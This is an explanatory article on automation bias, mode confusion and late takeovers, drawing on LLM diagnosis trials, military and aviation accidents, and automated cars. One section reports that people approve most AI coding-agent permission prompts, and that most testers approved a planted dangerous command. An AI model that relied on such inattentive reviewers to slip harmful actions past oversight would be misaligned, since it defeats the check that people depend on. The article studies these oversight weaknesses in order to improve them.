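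Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give reasons in fluent prose, so a wrong answer can read as well as a right one. A randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

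Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent and the group given some advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where their advice was sound, they scored about 28 points lower on the others. Physicians in both groups were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70 percent of each group looked at them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

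The trial shows that physicians trained to be critical of AI still followed errors they could have rejected. However, the AI's advice was wrong in half of all cases, and a hospital would not keep an adviser that unreliable. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show that physicians would have been better off without it. Other research partly fills this gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the level they reached unaided.

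A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed half of its 72 physicians an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour beside each ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the physicians avoided ChatGPT's errors partly by relying on other models.

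*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40 percent worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to rely too much on advice, in which case hiding the source of the advice would not prevent it.

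### Does adding a person help?

Experiments with planted errors show what happens when the machine is wrong, at an error rate the researchers choose. How well people and machines do together also depends on what happens when the machine is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Compared with the better of the two, the pairs did worse mainly on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

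It is tempting to read the shortfall as the cost of automation bias. Some simple arithmetic shows why that may be wrong. Suppose that the AI gets a share *a* of cases right. The person corrects a share *q* of its errors, but also spoils a share *r* of its correct answers by overruling them. The pair beats the AI alone only if

(1 − *a*) × *q* > *a* × *r*.

If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a person corrects 30 percent of its errors, those corrections fix 3 percent of all answers. The person can cancel that benefit by overruling one in 30 of the AI's correct answers. The better the AI is, the fewer mistaken overrulings it takes. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person may be accepting too much of its advice, rejecting too much, or doing both at different times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview of recent evidence, finds both habits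 in the literature, with people following AI advice when it is wrong and discounting it when it is right.

Vaccaro and her colleagues found that when people alone were better than the AI, human-AI pairs did better than either, presumably because those people were good judges of when to overrule it. When the AI was better, the pairs usually did worse than the AI alone.

The average may also depend on when the experiments were run and how the experimenters set up the task. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear loss or gain. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. It found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice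 and no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had no way to learn when to trust the AI.

Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers as they worked. In those studies, human-AI pairs did slightly better than the better partner alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. In the rest, pairs did worse by 0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice, with pairs gaining 0.30 with feedback and losing 0.31 without it. One plausible reading is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

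Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation across studies and that none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. Still, they make a fair case that the pessimistic average is specific to experiments that give participants no feedback. How well it also describes real work depends on the job. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the computer model was right, but a radiologist who dismisses a small tumour may find out a year later or never, so the conventional experiment resembles the radiologist's situation fairly well.

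*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier analysis to cover generative AI. AI agents searched for and read experiments, then extracted results from 420 papers. The same pattern held, with human-AI pairs outperforming people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailing the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each step. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which would also spare the person from deciding case by case whether to trust the AI.

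### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the shootdowns as an example of how an organisation can build automation bias into its routines.

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software can label each one friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded identification signal. In the automatic engagement mode, the system fires by itself unless someone stops it. In the semi-automatic mode, it ranks the threats and a person has to order each launch. Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. The system had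 also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

In both shootdowns the system had misclassified the aircraft. In some of the friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator made a commission error by confirming an attack on a mislabeled track. When the supervisor does nothing, requiring approval is safer than allowing a veto, but it doesn't protect against a supervisor who has learned to approve quickly. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained operators is in effect fully automatic.

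It is less certain how much of this was due to the operators' psychology. They had the authority to hold fire, but they had very little time, and the Army had trained them to use that time to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission. An operator who doubted a label would have needed another way to identify the aircraft. "Automation bias" describes what the crews did, but people far from the launchers made the training and design decisions that led to it.

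The US Navy took almost the opposite approach with Aegis, a similar system on its ships. Navy training emphasised that equipment can fail and that sailors must judge for themselves. In July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending. They seem to have failed to take in the information under stress, and there is no sign that they considered and rejected it. Still, the case shows that a person with the final say can make a disastrous decision even when the system's output is correct.

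### Ignoring a system that is often wrong

People also learn to disregard machines, usually because of false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, distinguishes two properties of a warning system: how well it can tell danger from safety, and where its designers set the threshold for an alert. For a system of a given ability, a lower threshold means fewer missed dangers but more false alerts.

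When danger is rare, even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alerts. If one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, a collision warning that sounds in 99 percent of dangerous encounters and 1 percent of safe ones will give 99 true alerts and 999 false ones over 100,000 encounters. A pilot who takes evasive action at every alert will do so needlessly about ten times out of eleven. Ignoring every alert will be right just as often, but will eventually lead to a collision.

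Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more dangerous encounters. If the warning sounded in 90 percent of dangerous encounters and 0.1 percent of safe ones, nearly half of the alerts would be real, and pilots would have more reason to believe them and respond. But the system would now miss ten dangerous encounters instead of one, and pilots who had come to trust it to warn them would be less likely to be looking out of the window.

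The Miami controller who discounted Flight 401's altitude reading had a sensible reason to doubt his display, but in this case the reading was correct. When an alert has roughly a one-in-eleven chance of being real, it is usually best to look for other evidence before obeying or dismissing it. This works only if checking is quick. An engineer with 200 alarms on a screen cannot investigate each one and has to guess which to ignore.

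### Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI coding agent proposes an action, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to a server, and waits for a person to allow it. These approval prompts are meant to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task or gone beyond its instructions. But most of the proposed actions are harmless, so the person faces the same long run of unnecessary interruptions as the pilot with the collision warning.

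Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. When the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that doesn't show individual permission prompts.

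The 97 percent approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of the commands if that many were fine. The same users reject plans more often, which shows that they are willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons, including that they have changed their minds or would prefer a different design, and a routine command to list some files gives them nothing to disagree with. Testing whether people review the prompts requires putting a bad command among the good ones and seeing who notices.

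Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked with the coding agent in a workspace built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

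Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with people getting used to clicking, but it could also reflect differences between the testers who worked through that many prompts and those who did not. Fatigue explains only the smaller part of the failure, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even early on, before they had much time to tire of prompts. They may have arrived with the habit of approving, or may never have thought of reading the prompts as part of the job.

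Anthropic published these results to support a product change that replaced most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review the prompts badly. The artificial workspace could also have made the testers look worse than real users, because they had no code of their own to lose. A developer about to wipe a company's database might read more carefully, though one in the middle of a difficult problem might read less carefully. Anthropic gives no figures for people asked only whether the same commands were dangerous, so some testers may have read the prompt without recognising the danger.

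Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study measured first encounters and cannot show whether people would do better on a second. The engineering students in the life-support experiment became more careful after seeing an aid fail, but testers who approved the dangerous command saw no harm follow, so they had no such reason to become more careful.

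## Mode confusion: misjudging what state the system is in

An operator who watches a machine closely and doubts its advice can still do the wrong thing if they misjudge what state the machine is in. For example, someone may press the right keys for a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on. Caps Lock is a mode, a state that determines what a given input or display means and what the system will do next.

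A mode error is an action that would have been right in another mode, and mode confusion is the false belief about the mode that leads to it. Automation surprise is a broader term, which Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applies whenever an automated system behaves differently than its operator expects. A driver who knows that the cruise control is on has not mistaken the mode, but may still be surprised when the car speeds up after the one ahead turns off the road.

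A mode error requires a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* therefore describes it as a joint breakdown of person and machine, not simply as human error.

### What makes mode errors likely

Mode errors are likely when a control or display has several meanings, when the mode changes without a command from the operator, or when the display shows the current mode poorly. Caps Lock meets the first condition because it changes what the letter keys type, and many password boxes make the problem worse by showing only dots, which hide whether the letters are capitals.

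Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that this no longer described aircraft. An airliner's flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when a pilot's setting would make the flight unsafe. Pilots can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing, because they don't know they need to step in.

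Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the fatal crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits programmed for the route. Pilots could select it by pulling the altitude knob. Choosing a lower altitude also activated it if the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot chose a lower altitude without realising how close the aircraft was to the old target, and so had no reason to look for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

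### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots follow such changes by having 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. The researchers built the flight around situations that they knew from earlier surveys had caused trouble, and they asked the pilots questions during the quiet stretches.

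Most pilots handled routine tasks such as changing the route easily. They did much worse when asked, just before take-off, how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, will push the levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of the 16 realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. One of the four who answered correctly was following what he took to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

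Later, the researchers cut off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Two symbols disappeared from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Eight pilots switched on the automatic approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down.

The study cannot show how often mode errors occur in ordinary flying, because the researchers chose situations likely to produce them. For take-off, pilots only described what they would do, and two suggested holding the levers back by hand, which might have worked. Still, most of the pilots were experienced, and the situations they didn't fully understand would have left them little time to think.

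### Comparing the machine with the user's idea of it

Designers can look for such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby's method uses state machines, which list the states a system can be in and give a rule for how each event changes the current state. The analyst writes one for the real system and another, usually simpler, for how the user believes it works, then applies the same events to both. If the two differ on something that matters, the design can surprise its user.

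Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet in an MD-88 with "altitude capture" armed, a setting that makes the aircraft level off at the selected altitude. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a separate mode for levelling off. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. The aircraft passed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

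The captain had armed altitude capture. Rushby assumed that a pilot believes it stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The table compares what a pilot with that belief would expect with what the autopilot does.

| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
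| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

When the aircraft nears the altitude, the autopilot disarms capture, which is harmless as long as the levelling-off mode stays on. But adjusting the rate of climb cancels that mode, leaving nothing to stop the climb. The pilot's only cue that capture had disarmed was that the letters "ALT" disappeared from a small window.

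Rushby gave both state machines to a program that tries every possible order of events, and it found this sequence in 0.24 seconds. A person could find it by hand in a system this small, but such programs routinely search tens of millions of states. The program was perhaps more useful for testing repairs. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson and her colleague Palmer had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft was level. When Rushby made that change, the program found that pressing the altitude-hold button now disarmed capture, which the pilot would not expect. After he fixed that, the program found that pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off no longer cancelled the manoeuvre. With one more change, the autopilot matched the pilot's belief in all seven states it could reach.

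Leveson searches a written specification for about 15 design features that tend to cause mode errors, such as mode changes that the operator did not command. She and Palmer found the original trap this way, by hand. They did not report the altitude-hold problem, though they warned that their repair might have side effects. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a paper from Leveson's group by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, traces many such traps to designers who concentrate on how software turns inputs into outputs.

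The state-machine method depends on how accurately the analyst describes what the pilot believes, and Rushby's description was a plausible guess. He also did not know whether his model of the autopilot matched the real one. The comparison shows that a surprise is possible, but not how often pilots will encounter it.

Rushby's method can also test displays. Degani and Heymann, whose work Rushby cites, described an autopilot that did not let pilots predict the results of some of their actions. Rushby modelled a forgetful pilot who checked an indicator light before every action, and found no surprises. Real crews in trouble are often looking elsewhere, and he acknowledges that his method does not cover the demands on their attention.

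### Air Inter Flight 148

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg when it flew into a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. It had been descending about four times as fast as it should have.

The A320's autopilot treated the number a pilot entered for the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode selected with a button. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, conversation on the cockpit voice recorder suggested that the crew wanted a descent of 3.3 degrees. In vertical-speed mode, the display would have shown "-33", meaning 3,300 feet a minute, which differed from "-3.3" only by a decimal point.

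At a ground speed of 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577, so an aircraft descending at that angle loses about 850 feet of altitude a minute.

| | Angle mode | Vertical-speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the entry | 3.3 degrees | 3,300 feet a minute |
| Descent rate at 145 knots | About 850 feet a minute | 3,300 feet a minute |
| Height lost per nautical mile | About 350 feet | About 1,370 feet |
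| Angle of descent at 145 knots | 3.3 degrees | About 12.7 degrees |

The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) explains that the French investigators could not establish the reason for the high rate of descent "with any degree of certainty". They thought it quite probable that the crew had either misunderstood the mode or entered the wrong value, but did not choose between the two. They considered a fault in the control panel very improbable. Many retellings nevertheless give the wrong mode as the established cause. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, for example, states without qualification that the crew did not notice which mode they were in.

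The crew seem more likely to have misunderstood the mode than to have dialled a wrong number, because a wrong number would have matched the digits of the angle they wanted only by coincidence. Other crews had made the same mistake. Gawron lists an A320 that nearly landed three miles short of Gatwick in July 1988, when the crew had set a three-degree path but the aircraft was in vertical-speed mode. In June 1990, another A320 pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees and caught the error only after dropping well below the proper path. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) records that a month after the Strasbourg crash, French authorities were already warning airlines about confusing the two modes.

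If this explanation is right, one control had two meanings and the display barely distinguished them, so the error did not require the autopilot to change mode by itself. The crew must also have missed the mistake, even though the nose was abnormally low and the speed was increasing. The investigators blamed this partly on the display, which they thought adequate for normal flight but poor at alerting a crew to a wrong entry. They also blamed a late change of plan, which left the pilots preoccupied with lining up on the runway, and the pilots themselves, who spoke little and skipped many of the required callouts. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system.

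### Asiana Flight 214

The crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 involved a mode change that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. The Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway in clear weather, and three of the 291 passengers died.

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set, which was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it does not control speed.

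At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots but slowing rapidly. Its engines were at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. Airline procedures required the crew to abandon the approach at that point. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100, when the aircraft was no longer able to climb.

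Here, the same selection could produce either a climb or a descent. The change to HOLD was also effectively uncommanded, because the pilot moved the levers to reduce power, not to stop the autothrottle from protecting his speed. Most of the 737 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had the opposite problem. They did not allow for an autothrottle that would push the levers forward again, whereas the Asiana crew relied on one that would leave the levers at idle.

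It is harder to say whether the display was too weak. All three pilots missed the change to HOLD, but they also missed the falling airspeed, which every pilot learns to watch. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, so the failure involved both complacency and mode confusion.

Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept control of the speed. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the approach first in its probable cause, and listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it as contributing factors. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain still training on the 777. Rushby had suggested running the mental model from one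 aircraft against the automation of another to see what pilots who switch aircraft need to relearn.

### USS *John S. McCain*

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was on its way to Singapore when it turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died in the collision. The crew controlled the ship from touch screens at several stations, and the commanding officer had ordered one sailor to steer and another to control the engines.

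According to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the sailors accidentally moved the steering to the second station while trying to move the throttles there. They also uncoupled the throttles, so that each now controlled the engines on only one side. The helmsman thought the steering had failed. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that the crew could have steered the ship throughout. The steering was in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring it by accident. Unequal thrust from the two sides, along with a brief rudder command from an emergency steering position, helped turn the ship towards the tanker.

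The throttle controls did one thing when coupled and another when uncoupled. For the helmsman, the loss of steering was also an uncommanded change, although a shipmate had caused it rather than the software. The screens probably showed the new arrangement poorly, but fatigue and ignorance of the equipment could also explain why nobody worked it out in time. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reproduced the NTSB's findings that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely, that the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and that the crew were acutely tired.

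### Cars with several levels of automation

Drivers of partly automated cars face similar problems with far less training than pilots or naval crews. A car might offer Level 2 automation on some roads and Level 3 on others. It steers itself at both levels, so they look nearly the same from the driver's seat. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 could stop watching the road even though Level 2 requires it.

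A car can also have modes with no name or symbol. For example, Ford's BlueCruise treated stationary vehicles differently above 65 mph. It is not known what either driver in the two fatal crashes believed about this threshold, so the crashes are not evidence of mode confusion. But a state machine written from the owner's manual would omit the threshold, even though it is part of the real system.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a mixed-reality display with six professional pilots who supervised up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots could let a drone fly itself, edit its route or fly it by hand. When a pilot took manual control, the drone's marker turned yellow on both maps and the word "Manual" appeared on the status panels.

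The researchers report that the display made mode changes clearer and that pilots could keep track of five to ten drones. With more drones, they tended to wait for alerts. The sample was small, at six professionals, and drone pilots differ importantly from drivers because they choose when to change mode, while a car may drop to a lower level of automation when the road changes.

### Is mode confusion just poor training?

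Poor knowledge of the equipment partly explains these errors. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the *McCain* collision as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB asked for better training on the 777's autothrottle modes. Experience also helped in the simulator study. Five of the six pilots in training entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

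But experience made a large difference on only a few tasks, and the pilots who remembered the autothrottle only when prompted had already learned the relevant fact. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, which people can recite but do not use when they need it. They recommend repeated practice in realistic situations, because the awkward cases are too rare for pilots to learn on the job. Such training might well prevent some mode errors, but it would have to cover every trap in the design, and pilots would have to remember each one under pressure.

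The state-machine method also answers the concern that "mode confusion" might be circular, as Dekker and Hollnagel said of complacency. An analyst can identify how the MD-88's autopilot could confuse pilots without knowing whether it ever has. Rushby suggests using the method to measure complexity too, since a machine may be too complicated for people to operate reliably if even the simplest mental model that accurately tracks it has a great many states. That would be a reason to simplify the design before asking for more training.

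The sceptic's case is strongest for the *McCain*, whose crew had not learned how to transfer steering from one station to another, a basic part of the job. Even so, Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, reported that in August 2019 Navy officials announced plans to replace the touch-screen controls on the Navy's destroyers with mechanical ones.

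## Taking back control: late and mistaken takeovers

A pilot or driver who knows that the automation has stopped still has to take over its job, and usually spends the first few seconds catching up with the situation. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", meaning that the person has lost track of what is going on, or lost skill over the years, because a machine has been doing the task.

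This knowledge is called situation awareness, and Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people keep track of complex systems, divides it into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from her phone and sees red lights ahead has reached the first level. She reaches the second when she realises that the lights belong to a stopped queue. At the third, she predicts that she will reach the back of the queue in four seconds and that the lane to her left will be clear by then. A glance may be enough for the first level, but without the other two she can't tell whether to brake or steer.

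In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with varying control over the decisions, helped by an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. The program then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and how much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people had gone from working out the answers to passively receiving them. If so, being out of the loop differs from complacency. Someone may watch every step a program takes and still be slow to take over, because following a decision requires less thought than making one.

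### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver watches a film, and the car sounds a takeover request because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. The driver must notice the sound and recognise what it means. She looks up at the road, puts her hands on the wheel and moves a foot to the brake. She must then work out what is wrong and what the surrounding traffic is doing, choose between braking and changing lanes, and do it without hitting the car beside her. These steps overlap, and she may well be holding the wheel before she understands the situation.

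The time it takes to grip the wheel is a poor measure of a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites research in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another, perhaps because reaching for the controls is close to a reflex. The time they need to start controlling the car deliberately varies much more. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to do this in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. They could presumably reach the controls just as quickly in heavy traffic, so they probably spent the extra time working out where the other cars were.

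A fast takeover can be a bad one. Liang and colleagues report that very short deadlines make drivers respond sooner but also overreact. A startled jerk of the wheel could pass the usual test for deliberate control, which is met when the driver first turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over almost immediately when the autopilot disconnected, but about a minute later they stalled the aircraft, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost lift. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had just left to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings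 became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode that no longer protected the aircraft from a stall.

The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report. The crew heard the disconnection alarm and saw that they had lost reliable speeds, but no message clearly indicated that the readings disagreed. The standard response was to hold a set nose angle and engine power until the readings recovered, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began sounding continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling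 fast. It hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone aboard.

In Endsley's terms, the crew noticed much of what was happening but did not understand it. They knew the autopilot was off and the speeds were unreliable, but they never recognised the stall. More time might not have saved them, since three pilots, one of them newly arrived, failed to diagnose the stall in the minutes they had.

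Breaking Defense, a military news site, attributes the failure to surprise and panic, and writes that investigators had no explanation for why the co-pilot kept pulling back. The BEA did consider surprise important, but it also offered several more specific explanations:

- The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there.
- They had rarely met stall warnings in training, and the first ones on this flight were so brief that they could have seemed false.
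- The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the display, disappeared and came back, and at times it called for the nose to go up.
- The crew may have mistaken the shaking of the aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast.

The stall warning was also misleading later on. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the data it relied on. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. The BEA could not establish which of these factors influenced the pilot flying, partly because the flight recorder did not store what his display showed. But the factors suggest different remedies, since training pilots to cope with shock would not correct guidance bars that point the wrong way.

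Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, made Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks more bluntly. He told Breaking Defense that a person who takes over such a task in an emergency may have no chance of success. That seems too harsh for Flight 447. The autopilot could not function without reliable airspeed readings, but the pilots had a workable procedure. They lacked practice in it and a display that would have prompted them to use it.

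### How long drivers take

Researchers have timed drivers' takeovers, mostly in simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from the takeover request, or from the event on the road if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average of 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

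The table gives some of the differences they found when a study compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at something hands-free, such as a film | +0.29 seconds |
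| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Request with sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each. Age had no consistent effect.

The first row makes the overall average hard to interpret. Drivers take longer when they are given more time, so a slow takeover may only mean that the driver had no need to hurry. The group that averaged 19.79 seconds had a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly. The effect of a previous takeover, by contrast, means that simulator averages may understate how long car owners would take. A volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen and may get several attempts, while a car owner may receive a first urgent request after months of uneventful driving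 to work.

Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 real-road takeovers, reported by four vehicle manufacturers, that took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may have been more alert than ordinary owners, especially if they were testing the cars, so the average does not establish how quickly owners would take over.

Averages also hide the slow drivers, who are the ones most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, and add that they measured how quickly people took over, not how well. In heavy traffic, for example, Körber's drivers took an average of 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would need more than 7.1 seconds.

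At 70 mph, a car covers 31.3 metres every second. The last column below adds about 70 metres for hard braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road.

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance covered | Distance to a complete stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 94 metres | 164 metres |
| 7.1 seconds | 222 metres | 292 metres |
| 10 seconds | 313 metres | 383 metres |

A warning that comes 200 metres before a stationary lorry would be enough for the average driver and useless to the slowest.

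### Ten seconds and a fallback

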